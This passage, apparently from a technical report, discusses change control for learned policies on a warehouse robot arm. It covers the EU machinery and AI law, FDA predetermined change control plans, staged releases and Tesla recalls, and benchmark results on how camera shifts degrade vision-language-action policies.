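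On the narrow reading, a model must keep learning in service. Supporters of this reading can cite a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, that excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving". Other passages refer to a machine's learning phase and to hazards that may arise during its life as its behaviour evolves. This language fits a machine that changes after sale. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, also takes the term to mean self-learning, and is concerned that behaviour learned later could go beyond what the manufacturer originally assessed.

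Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broad reading. It says a model that adapted during training still counts after its developers freeze it, because learned behaviour is hard to predict no matter when the learning took place. Another recital gives this argument some support. It bases the need for outside assessment on data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen neural network certainly has the first two. The second half of the exclusion also gives some support, because it describes software programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which is an odd description of a trained network. But Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from the broad reading, and its article refers to "expert interpretations" without naming any.

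The wording slightly favours the narrow reading, but the reasons behind the rule support the broad one. Official guidance has not settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a progress report from a company that makes compliance software, says the Commission's machinery experts approved four chapters of a non-binding guide on 5 November 2026. The drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. A cautious manufacturer would therefore go to a notified body.

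The choice between type-examination and self-assessment affects how quickly a company can update its detector. Under type-examination, a manufacturer has to tell the notified body about changes to the approved design that may affect compliance, so a retrained detector would probably go back to that body. A manufacturer that assesses its own product can assess the retrained detector itself.

The broad reading would also impose requirements on the picking policy. A control system with self-evolving behaviour, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space", even if the system performs no safety function. Mahler notes that users often choose a robot's tasks and working area, and that new software or a new hand may require wider limits. The article leaves the details to future standards. If the rule covers frozen policies,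 a developer would need some evidence that new weights keep the arm within its task, which is more than the safety-function view requires.

### The AI omnibus of July 2026

A person detector could also fall under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which sets extra requirements for high-risk systems. According to Mahler, AI in a machine's safety component counts as high-risk when the Machinery Regulation requires a third party to assess it. A manufacturer would then have had to satisfy both laws.

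An amending law known as the AI omnibus removed most of this overlap. The European Union published it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later. It moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annexes, so the high-risk duties no longer apply to machinery directly. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German commission for workplace safety and standards, describes this change as a late proposal that long remained contentious.

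The duties will return through the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text that requires the Commission to add them by delegated act, a form of secondary law. The act must apply by 2 August 2028. Its requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The quality-management article includes procedures for managing modifications to an AI system, so the machinery rules should eventually contain an explicit change-control duty for high-risk AI, although nobody knows yet how detailed it will be.

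Until suitable machinery standards exist, manufacturers may use standards adopted under the AI Act as evidence that they meet the AI requirements. EUROGIP stresses that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. The European Commission has been reviewing about 670 older machinery standards and plans to restrict some where they don't cover new subjects such as AI. A manufacturer that relies on an old standard for a learned person detector could still need a notified body.

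Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act is still an open question. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) report that on 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification, which clarify existing duties without adding any. Because the classification can depend on third-party assessment, the meaning of "self-evolving" may determine both who approves a frozen detector and whether the new AI requirements apply. On the narrow reading, some manufacturers might avoid both the notified body and those requirements.

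### Three changes to the warehouse arm

If the developer changes only the weights of the picking policy, and the policy runs separately from the safety controller, IEC 61508's modification procedure doesn't apply. The integrator confirms that the separation still exists and counts the protective stops.

The European test takes more thought to apply. An update that the manufacturer planned and assessed is not a substantial modification, but someone has to decide whether an unplanned update creates a hazard. Suppose the new policy has learned to toss light boxes onto the belt, which saves time. A box could now hit a person standing outside the scanner zone. If the integrator has to add a gate, connected to the safety controller, that stops the arm when opened, the modification is substantial. Someone has to watch the arm work to discover the tossing, so even this narrow legal test can require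 a trial of the new policy.

**A new speed limit.** Suppose the weights stay the same, but the integrator raises the monitored speed limit from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s because the customer wants more boxes per hour. The arm has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at the new limit. In this invented case, its stopping time with the new gripper rises from 0.45 to 0.55 seconds. The required scanner distance, including the extra 6 cm for the longer tool, becomes 1.6 × (0.10 + 0.55) + 1.00 + 0.06 = 2.10 m, which is 5 cm more than the current setting of 2.05 m.

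The standards are much stricter about changing this one number than about replacing the entire policy. A technician must not raise the limit unless the integrator analyses the effects, enlarges the scanner zone, measures the stop again and records the new settings.

The change may still not be a substantial modification. If the manufacturer's instructions allow limits up to 1.5 m/s, the manufacturer foresaw the change. Even if they don't, enlarging the scanner zone adjusts an existing device, while the definition refers to adding guards or protective devices. But if the aisle is too narrow for a larger zone and the integrator has to install a gate that stops the arm, the change may be a substantial modification.

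The overhead camera starts outside the safety layer. If a technician fits a slightly different lens, the expected result on this view is a few missed boxes. The integrator then also sends the camera's images to a neural network that detects people.

In a cautious design, the floor scanner keeps its full zone and the network only slows the arm a little earlier. The safety calculation doesn't depend on the network, so the network is at level C, but people may come to rely on it anyway. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery considered a similar problem with physical guards. Its position is that if a manufacturer adds a guard the law doesn't require, the guard must still meet every requirement for guards. In its example, a user sees an unnecessary safety switch on a guard, assumes that opening the guard makes the machine safe, and doesn't turn off the power. A shelf restocker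 who is used to the arm slowing early could make the same kind of mistake.

In a more ambitious design, the integrator shrinks the scanner zone to 1.20 m because the camera detects people sooner. The network now performs a safety function, so it moves to level A. Its weights, the lens, the camera mount, the exposure setting and the computer come under strict change control. If the manufacturer did not plan for this change, it is probably a substantial modification, since the smaller zone increases the risk and the integrator has to connect a new protective device to the safety controller. Whether a notified body must assess the network depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving".

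A company that applies the safety-function view needs a current list of everything each safety function uses, and someone has to check every proposed change against it. Otherwise a developer could lengthen a camera's exposure to help the policy read labels without ever learning that the stop function uses the same camera. The longer exposure could blur the image of a person walking past.

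## The view that tests agreed in advance should decide

Supporters of this view argue that people can learn little about a retrained policy without running it. When Qin and colleagues changed only the random seed in training, some of the resulting policies succeeded far more often than others. The best and worst policies would look identical on a change form, and an engineer could study the training recipe and the safety case without learning which ones would drop boxes. They conclude that the team should measure what the changed robot does and compare the results with thresholds the team wrote down in advance. A new version must pass this test, called a release gate, before deployment.

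Tests can also find problems that nobody thought to report. A joint sensor that has shifted by two degrees leaves no error in the log, but a team that repeats the same set of picks every week will see the arm miss more boxes. A test that records where the arm releases each box would also show if the policy has started tossing them.

A team has to set the thresholds before testing because people who have seen bad results are tempted to excuse them. In the invented comparison of two warehouse policies, the new version completed more picks but had 15 unsafe trials in a hundred, compared with 6 for the old one. With a customer waiting for faster picking, a team could easily persuade itself that 15 is tolerable, or that some of the trials were unfair. If the team had agreed beforehand on a maximum of 6, the new version would fail.

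Regulators and developers apply this idea differently. A regulator reviews the planned changes and their tests before the product goes on sale. The best-documented example comes from medical devices. A developer usually sets its own criteria for moving a new version forward and puts each version through increasingly realistic tests.

### The American plan for medical devices

A medical device manufacturer normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If a developer retrains the device's model every few months, the manufacturer would have to keep applying. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

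FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what goes into a plan for a device that uses AI. The August 2025 edition keeps the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and validating them, and an impact assessment. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that this edition also covers when a change still needs a new application, with a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

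The description should contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also states whether software will install them automatically, whether every device will get the same version, and how often to expect updates. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the update itself. Developers must not have access to the test data while they train the model. The FDA also asks what prevents them from gradually learning the contents of a test set through repeated use. The manufacturer writes the pass criteria into the protocol before any retraining starts. If a new version misses a criterion and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

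In the impact assessment, the manufacturer works out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Under this form of the view, the manufacturer therefore still does impact analysis, but does it once, in advance, for a family of changes, and then tests each new version.

One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows new phones if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer tests two such phones, finds that the software performs equally well on them, and can add them without a new application. A heat-sensing camera would need a new application because the plan doesn't include it. So would a version for patients to use themselves, because it brings risks that the plan doesn't address.

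Another example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer makes a change that is in its plan, but has to establish the correct answers for the test by a different method from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer needs a new application even though its plan listed the change.

The guidance is not legally binding, but an authorised plan is. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can generally no longer sell the device lawfully, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Few internal release gates carry a comparable penalty.

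### Changes foreseen under the AI Act

European law contains a shorter version of the same idea. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the law) after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in service, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment.

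A picking policy that a developer retrains in its laboratory and then ships with fixed weights doesn't learn in service, so this exemption doesn't clearly apply to it. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification probably does help, because it excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. Neither Article 43(4) nor the recital requires pass criteria or a rule for updates that fail them. The FDA's plan is much stricter on both points.

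Article 43(4) no longer applies directly to robots, because the European Union's AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed machinery from the article's scope. The Commission must carry the AI Act's technical documentation requirements over into the machinery rules, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 43. A maker of a high-risk robot may therefore have to document its planned changes, but the exemption for those changes would have to come from the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification.

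### A plan for the warehouse arm

The FDA's rules don't apply to warehouses, but the integrator and the model developer could write a similar plan for the arm. The figures here are invented.

| Planned change | Limits | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the picking policy | Same network, cameras and action scaling; boxes up to 5 kg; one release a month at most | A new task, such as unloading pallets |
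| Replace the overhead camera | At least 640 by 480 pixels; focal length within 2%; position within 5 mm | A depth camera; any use of the images to detect people |
| Execute more or less of each action chunk | 0.3 to 0.6 seconds before requesting a new one | A different control rate |

The plan doesn't cover a new gripper, a higher speed limit or a smaller scanner zone, so each goes through an ordinary impact analysis. For the three planned changes, the parties agree on pass criteria before the developer starts work. The last column shows how the new policy from the earlier comparison would perform, with invented results for the added measures.

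| Measure | Pass criterion | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe successes in 100 trials | At least 77 | 78, pass |
| Unsafe trials in 100 | At most 6 | 15, fail |
| Boxes released more than 5 cm above the belt | None | None, pass |
| Slowest response from image to command | 300 milliseconds | 210 milliseconds, pass |
| Protective stops per hour, first week on site | At most 16 | Not tested |

The policy fails on one measure, so the developer records the result and keeps the old version in service. The limit on protective stops comes from the wear calculation for the contactor. At 16 stops an hour over 4,000 working hours a year, the contactor makes 64,000 operations a year. It would reach 1.3 million operations in 20.3 years, just over the 20-year life that designers commonly assume. With only 100 trials, an unchanged policy could exceed the limit of 6 unsafe trials by chance, so a real plan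 would have to choose the number of trials as carefully as the threshold.

The plan also has to prevent a slow decline. Suppose a new version may have up to three fewer safe successes than the version it replaces. The number could fall from 80 to 78, 76 and then 74 over three releases, and each release would pass. The FDA recommends testing a new version against the original device as well as the latest one. With a fixed floor of 77, three below the original, the version that scores 76 fails. Srivastava's scheme did not solve this problem of small changes that add up. Testing against the original is a practical solution, at least for anything the tests measure.

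### A release, stage by stage

A developer that releases new policies regularly would usually begin by replaying logged data, which takes a few hours and puts nobody at risk. The developer feeds a week of recorded images, joint angles and instructions to the new policy and compares its outputs with those of the old one. Crashes and missing files show up immediately, as does a wrong scaling record, which makes every sideways step 2.5 times too long. Replay is good for rejecting broken policies, but it can't justify approving a new one, because the new policy's actions have no effect on the recorded images.

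In simulation, the policy's actions change what its cameras see, so it can carry out complete picks. The developer can also put a simulated hand next to the box in all 10,000 trials, which would be unsafe with a real hand. But the results are less reliable if the simulator models something badly, such as a suction cup peeling off dusty cardboard. The developer can check the simulator by running the old version in it. If the old version succeeds in 97% of simulated trials but only 85% of real ones, the simulator is too easy, and a score of 98% for the new version is little evidence of how well it will do on real picks.

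Hardware trials come next, behind a fence and at reduced speed to begin with. The team should alternate between the old and new versions on the same boxes, so that fading daylight or a worn suction cup affects both. It helps if the people who classify the outcomes don't know which version was running. The team also needs to measure contact force and dropped loads. For medical software that drives hardware, the FDA likewise wants the tests to cover the effect on the hardware.

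The new version can then run beside the old one at a customer's site, which engineers often call shadow mode. It receives live images and computes actions, but the robot doesn't carry them out. The developer learns how the new policy reacts to things the laboratory didn't have, such as a new brand of shiny box, and whether the site's computer is fast enough. As with replay, the old policy's actions determine what the cameras see, so the test can't show what the new policy would see after its own actions. The test can also change how the working robot behaves, because the old policy may respond later if both policies share a processor.

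In a staged release, the new version controls a few robots first, and the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose each arm makes 2,000 picks a day and the new policy throws a box into the aisle once in 20,000 picks. A few hundred hardware trials would almost certainly miss this. On 5 arms it would happen about once every two days, and on all 200 arms about 20 times a day. The developer should decide in advance how long each stage lasts and which events end it. The people who work near those 5 arms are taking part in a test, so the site should tell them. During the release the fleet runs two versions, so someone has to record which arm has which.

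The last element is rollback, returning to the old version. Restoring only the old weights may not be enough, because if the new policy came with a different scaling record, the old policy could move the arm too far. The developer therefore has to keep the complete previous configuration and practise restoring it. Nobody can undo a camera replacement remotely, so the arm has to stand still until a technician arrives. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for resetting devices to an earlier version.

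Laboratories have published parts of this sequence. *ZEST* covers the step from simulator to hardware, and Qin and colleagues' automatic gate covers the decision to replace the current version. Nomagic's report of fewer stalls in customers' warehouses doesn't give the threshold the new model had to meet before deployment. A more detailed account of a release is available for driver-assistance software in cars, because a company whose update causes a safety defect has to tell the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), what happened.

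### An update that Tesla withdrew within a day

In October 2021 Tesla was testing a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Beta), with a limited group of customers. The system handled some driving tasks while the driver remained responsible. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes how an update to these cars introduced a fault.

Tesla sent out the update late on Saturday, 23 October. By the next morning customers were reporting that their cars gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version of the software, or did both.

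Engineers had reproduced the fault and found its cause by that evening. Each car had two computer chips, and one slept in certain parking modes to save power. After the update, the chips could lose communication with each other when the car woke up. The neural networks that processed video on the sleeping chip then ran less regularly than they should. As a result, the system could calculate a negative velocity for nearby vehicles, which could trigger the warnings and the brakes.

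Tesla tested a corrected version overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning and decided on a formal recall on Tuesday. It had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla's first filing, on 29 October, had listed 11,704, although the company identified the cars from its own release records.

Tesla's report attributes the fault to communication between the chips, not to a newly trained network, so an impact analysis that covered only the weights would have missed it. A long series of test drives might also have missed it if the car was already fully awake at the start of each one. The report describes tests of the correction but doesn't describe any tests of the original update before its release.

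The staged release limited the damage, since only the test group had the update. But the group had to be fairly large for the defect to be noticed. Tesla estimated that all 11,728 cars had the defect, but it received only one report for every 300 of them. At that rate, a first stage of 100 cars would have produced an average of a third of a report in the same time, and Tesla might well have gone on to the next stage. The reports also came from customers, who found the defect on public roads. An operator of warehouse arms can't rely on such reports, because a shelf restocker may not know that an arm is behaving differently from last week or whom to tell.

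Rollback also carried a risk, because some cars went without automatic emergency braking for up to a day or so. That was probably safer than braking at random, but a developer should make this kind of choice before a release rather than after a fault appears.

### Who chooses the tests

The main objection to this view is that developers usually write their own tests, and can write ones that their product will pass. Another Tesla update shows how this can go wrong even when the software works as designed. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) says that in October 2020 the company gave its test group a "rolling stop" function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* says that, under certain conditions, the function let a car pass through a junction without stopping completely, even though every road there had a stop sign. In January 2022,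 after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla decided to recall the cars and disable the function, which had been available for 15 months.

A test of whether the cars followed their design would not have stopped this release, because they were designed to roll through the junction. The criterion itself needed outside scrutiny. NHTSA raised a related problem in 2021 by asking Tesla why it had not issued a recall when it updated its Autopilot system to detect emergency vehicles better (Claims Journal, 2021). If a company treats a safety repair as a routine update, outsiders may never learn that the earlier version had a problem.

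Defenders of testing reply that someone other than the developer should approve the criteria. The FDA does this before a device goes on sale, and recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the test methods and the performance that a new version must reach. For the warehouse arm, the integrator could set the safety thresholds and keep a set of test boxes that the developer never sees. The integrator should also receive every failed result. If a bad version has a one-in-five chance of passing by luck and the developer can try five times without reporting failures, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

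This is a good reply to the charge of self-serving tests, but it works only where an outsider has the authority and expertise to refuse. It also doesn't help with harms that nobody thought to test for. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor that detects when someone's condition becomes unstable, then notices that the model can also predict instability in advance. The manufacturer needs a new application before it can offer prediction as a use of the device. A hospital can ignore an ability that the manufacturer doesn't advertise, but a robot policy that has learned to toss boxes will toss them whether or not anyone has approved it.

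The warehouse plan tests for tossing only because someone had already imagined it. Ordinary pick trials with the heavier gripper would not have revealed that the scanner zone was too short, because nobody walks towards the arm in those trials. The integrator found the problem through impact analysis, and anyone writing a test plan needs some of the same analysis to decide what to include.

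## How far a change of camera, lens or calibration moves behaviour

Replacing the overhead camera changes the images the policy receives. If other software uses the same camera to measure distances, those measurements change too. Engineers can use geometry to calculate the measurement errors almost exactly, but they have to run the policy to find out how it reacts to the new images.

### How a lens changes a distance

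In the simplest model of a camera, light from each point in the scene passes through a pinhole and lands on the sensor. Similar triangles give the point's position in the image:

x = f × X ÷ Z

X is the point's sideways distance from the camera's axis, and Z is its distance from the camera along that axis. The point appears x pixels from the centre of the image, and f is the focal length, also in pixels. An object of width W therefore spans w = f × W ÷ Z pixels. Software that knows f and W can estimate how far away the object is:

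Z = f × W ÷ w

Suppose the integrator adds a camera facing along the aisle, with software that estimates a person's distance from the width of their shoulders in the image, assuming an actual width of 45 cm. The focal length is 600 pixels, so a person 2.00 m away spans 600 × 0.45 ÷ 2.00 = 135 pixels. A technician then fits a lens with a 4% shorter focal length, 576 pixels, and the same person at the same distance spans 129.6 pixels. If the software still uses 600, it calculates the distance as 600 × 0.45 ÷ 129.6 = 2.08 m.

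The person is 8 cm closer than the software calculates, so the arm would slow or stop too late. When the integrator reset the floor scanner after the gripper change, the new setting left a margin of 11 cm. If a camera replaced the scanner, the error from this lens would use up most of that margin. The error grows with distance, to 12.5 cm at 3 m. A stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two images, would have the same error if both its lenses changed, because its formula also multiplies by f.

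Estimating distance from apparent size is imprecise even with the right lens. If the estimate assumes shoulders 45 cm wide, someone with 40 cm shoulders standing 2.00 m away would seem to be 2.25 m away, and the lens error is added to that.

The formula also depends on resolution, because f is in pixels. If someone halves the resolution to save bandwidth and the software keeps the old f, a person 2.00 m away will seem to be 4.00 m away.

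For the overhead camera, the same 4% error shifts positions sideways. The software places a box 50 cm from the camera's axis at 48 cm but places a box on the axis correctly, so a technician who checks one box in the middle of the picture would find nothing wrong.

### Why the policy still depends on the camera

Recalibration means remeasuring the focal length f and the camera's position and entering the new values. This corrects the distance software but has no effect on a policy that doesn't use those values.

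Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, trace the policy's dependence to a mismatch between its input and its output. An image shows where things are relative to the camera, but most policies output movements relative to the robot's base. The conversion is:

movement relative to the base = R × movement relative to the camera

The rotation matrix R describes how the camera is turned relative to the robot. An ordinary policy doesn't receive R. During training it learns one conversion from camera to robot coordinates, spread through its weights, and it keeps using that conversion after someone moves the camera.

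If the camera has turned by 10° and the policy makes no correction, a 20 cm reach ends about 3.5 cm from its target. The policy gets new images before each action chunk, so it can correct some of the error during the reach, but not during the last chunk. A lens with a shorter focal length has a milder effect. A box 50 cm from the camera's axis now appears where a box at 48 cm used to, so the policy will probably reach about 2 cm short. That error hardly matters for a suction cup on a large carton, but it could make a gripper miss a mug handle.

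A simulation experiment in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers gave their policy the exact location of the target object in each image, so it didn't have to find the object. It succeeded in 88.6% of trials with the usual camera and 9.8% after camera shifts. Changes to lighting and background each lowered its success rate by less than two percentage points. They conclude that the policy had learned a link between image position and arm movement that holds only for the camera position used in training.

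### The 2025 baseline

The most widely used test of such changes dates from October 2025. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took the 40 simulated tabletop tasks of an existing benchmark, LIBERO, and disturbed them in seven ways:

- **Camera viewpoint:** the external camera moves up to twice as far away, shifts to another point on a sphere around the scene, or turns by 2° to 10°.
- **Robot starting position:** the arm's joints start at different angles.
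- **Lighting:** the light's colour or direction, the highlights or the shadows change.
- **Background:** walls, floors or work surfaces get new textures.
- **Sensor noise:** software adds motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog or the distortion of textured glass.
- **Object layout:** extra objects appear, or the target object moves.
- **Instructions:** a language model rewrites the command.

The benchmark contains 10,030 of the 14,000 variants generated, leaving out those that all or nearly all of the test models solved. Its scores are therefore useful for comparing models and types of disturbance, but not for estimating how often a working robot would fail after someone knocks its camera.

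Moving the camera lowered success rates far more than changing the lighting or background. OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available VLA, succeeded in 97.1% of trials with nothing changed. On the benchmark, it succeeded in 56.4% of trials with a moved camera, 88.7% with changed lighting and 93.3% with a new background. The success rate of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 94.2% to 13.8% when the camera moved, but only to 85.0% when the lighting changed.

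The benchmark moves only the external camera, so a model with a wrist camera still has one familiar view, and that makes a large difference. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained without the wrist camera scored 10.4% on camera shifts. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. The wrist view also helps explain the good lighting scores, because changes in the room's lighting affect it less. The original OpenVLA, which has only the external view, scored 8.1% with changed lighting.

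Two disturbances together degraded performance more than expected from their separate effects. In the warehouse, if a technician remounts the overhead camera on the same day that an electrician replaces the lights, the combination could cause a regression that neither change would cause alone.

### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on the same tests. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the ABot-M0 model once on every variant, without training it on the disturbances. It succeeded in 8,027 of 10,030 trials (80.0%). *ΔWAM* (2026), a paper on robot models that also learn to predict future video, lists several other models above 80%.

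| Model | Source | Camera | Lighting | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 13.8% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 56.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 version | Ma and colleagues | 65.7% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | *ΔWAM* | 75.8% | 96.5% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| π0.5 | *ΔWAM* | 75.4% | 96.9% | 94.6% | 85.7% |

Camera shifts are still among the changes that models handle worst. Of the seven categories, π0.5, the successor to π0, scores lowest on camera shifts. Cosmos Policy and the ABot-M0 version score lower only when the robot's starting position changes. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* after redesigning the part of a VLA that outputs actions. Their model scored 98.3% with changed lighting, 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a different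 starting position.

The model introduced in *ΔWAM* scored 60.9% on camera shifts. The paper reports a total of 87.8% across seven categories, but weighting the category scores by number of variants gives about 82.8%. On a similar benchmark for two-armed robots, the model's score fell from 92.2% to 19.1% when the camera moved, and camera shifts were the worst category for five of the six models tested.

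These scores come from models with different training data and different cameras, so small gaps between them mean little. *ΔWAM* lists π0 at 13.8% on camera shifts in the original test and at 61.0% in a rerun. π0.5 scores 75.4% in the table, but Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured 16.8% for a version they trained only on the usual view, with the wrist camera hidden (*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*). An integrator therefore can't judge from a model's name how far its camera may move.

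### Three ways to reduce the dependence

Developers can train a policy on many camera positions. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT this way on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate under camera shifts from 55.6% to 92.8%. However, the training views were only about 5° from the test views, so the result shows little about unfamiliar positions.

Huang and colleagues went further and penalised a policy for responding differently to two views of the same moment. They reset a simulator to a recorded state and rendered it from the usual camera and from a shifted one. During training, the policy had to minimise:

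average error of the two predictions + 0.10 × (difference between the predictions)²

With the wrist camera hidden, the policy trained with the penalty reached 87.2% success on the benchmark's camera shifts, compared with 79.8% for training on the same image pairs without the penalty. Applying the penalty to images of different moments reduced success to 25.8%.

They then tested three tasks on a real arm, with the camera in three positions not used in training. The policy trained with the penalty succeeded in 67 of 90 trials, and the one trained without it succeeded in 48 of 90. Even with the penalty, the policy failed 16 of 30 attempts to take headphones off a stand, mostly just before contact, when the new views hid the thin headband. The penalty also didn't help with camera shifts in every direction. In simulation, it made policies trained with the camera raised by 8° do worse at 15°.

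In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) keep the policy unchanged and use an image-generation model to convert pictures from the moved camera into the view from its original position. For the largest shifts of the external camera, up to 15 cm and 60°, this raised π0.5's success rate in simulation from 45.0% to 92.5%. On a real arm with one of its two cameras moved, success on four tasks, with ten trials per task, stayed close to the level at the original camera position.

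This method needs accurate calibration of both the old and the new camera, and it adds about 30 milliseconds per image. It can also make the robot less successful. Success on long tasks fell from 49.0% to 33.2% before Heo and colleagues adapted the image generator to the simulator's graphics. The method is least reliable where objects block the view, because it fills the hidden areas with generated content. Any software that detects people should therefore receive the original image.

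The wrist camera needs particular care. Heo and colleagues found that moving it by 3 cm can halve the success rate. On long simulated tasks, π0.5 averaged 28.6% after shifts of the wrist camera and 49.0% after shifts of the external camera.

Li and colleagues built CamVLA, a policy that predicts a movement relative to the camera and, separately, the camera's rotation R, then multiplies the two. It needs camera calibration only during training. They tested it on a real arm with five household tasks, moving each of three cameras in an arc around the robot's base. Each figure in the table covers 300 trials.

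| Camera moved by | π0 | π0 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 63.3% | 79.0% |
| 5° | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| 10° | 39.3% | 55.3% |
| 15° | 16.0% | 29.3% |

For a camera 1 m from the base, 5° is a shift of about 9 cm. CamVLA and plain π0 each lost at least ten percentage points at 5°, even though they had trained on five camera positions. CamVLA is better at every angle, but it loses slightly more points than plain π0 between 0° and 15°.

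Performance can drop from a new viewpoint even when the policy has the correct camera geometry. In simulation, Li and colleagues gave CamVLA the true camera position, but success fell from 52.3% to 26.3% when they spaced the training views 45° apart instead of 15°. They attribute most of this loss to the unfamiliar appearance of the scene. The pinhole formula can't predict whether the policy will recognise a box from a new side, because it only calculates where the box will appear in the image.

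Each of these remedies is itself a change that needs change control. The methods of Huang and Li produce new weights, which require repeating the full round of policy tests. Heo's method adds a second learned model to the robot, along with a calibration that has to stay correct. Where possible, mounting the new camera exactly where the old one was, with a matching lens, is usually a smaller change.

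### Lenses, exposure, resolution and compression

None of these studies measures success after a change of focal length, exposure, resolution or compression alone. The overview in *LIBERO-Plus* mentions field of view, but its detailed list of camera changes covers only distance, position and orientation. Heo and colleagues come closest to a lens test. They ran their method with a stereo camera, a depth camera and an iPhone, each held by hand, but describe the outcome without giving success rates.

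Some results can substitute for the missing tests. A lens with a 4% shorter focal length shrinks the picture about as much as moving the camera 4% further away, and the benchmark includes distance changes from 1% to 100%. The π0.5 version that Huang's team trained on one view succeeded in only 1.1% of trials across that range. That is a reason to test a lens change, but the published scores combine all the distances, so they don't predict the result of a 4% change.

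Exposure affects both brightness and motion blur. The lighting scores suggest that a policy with a wrist camera tolerates moderate changes in brightness. Blur may matter more, since OpenVLA-OFT scored 75.8% on the sensor-noise variants and the version without a wrist camera scored 49.9%.

A new resolution can also change an object's shape in the image. Many policies shrink every image to a small square, such as 224 by 224 pixels. If the software squashes the picture to fit, a square box appears 75% as wide as it is tall with a 640 by 480 camera, and 56% with a 1280 by 720 camera. Cropping the picture instead would keep the shape but might cut off the end of the conveyor. The effects of compression are harder to predict, so a team that changes it has little choice but to test the policy by running it.

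### From failed tasks to harm

The benchmark scores record only whether the robot completed the task, not collisions, contact force or how close the arm came to a person, so they are not evidence that a moved camera makes a robot dangerous. In Heo's real-robot trials, the arm usually moved near the target and then failed to grasp or place the object precisely. A miss like this is safe beside an empty conveyor but could injure someone whose hand is resting on the next box.

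A change can also reduce safety without reducing task success. With the 4% shorter lens, the policy might pick as well as before even though the distance software places people 8 cm too far away. Pick trials would not detect that error, so the team has to check the distances separately.

The studies justify treating a camera change as a change in behaviour. If a 5° shift alters the outcome of one trial in ten, the arm is moving differently, and the results of safety tests that depended on its old movements may no longer apply. Whether the arm is more dangerous depends on what is within its reach and which limits the safety layer enforces. To find out, the team has to repeat the camera shifts and record whether each trial succeeded and whether it was safe.

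### A regression procedure for a camera change

Suppose the overhead camera fails and the only replacement has the lens with a 4% shorter focal length. The plan for the warehouse arm allowed a difference of up to 2%, so this change needs an impact analysis and its own tests. The figures below are invented.

The integrator starts by recalibrating. A technician photographs a printed pattern at several heights and positions, including the corners of the picture, and software calculates the focal length, lens distortion and camera position. The technician then places the pattern in spots that weren't used in the calculation and compares the positions the software reports with tape measurements. If the error exceeds 5 mm anywhere, the technician repeats the calibration. Someone also has to confirm that every program has the new values, since even one program still using the old file can bring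 back the original error.

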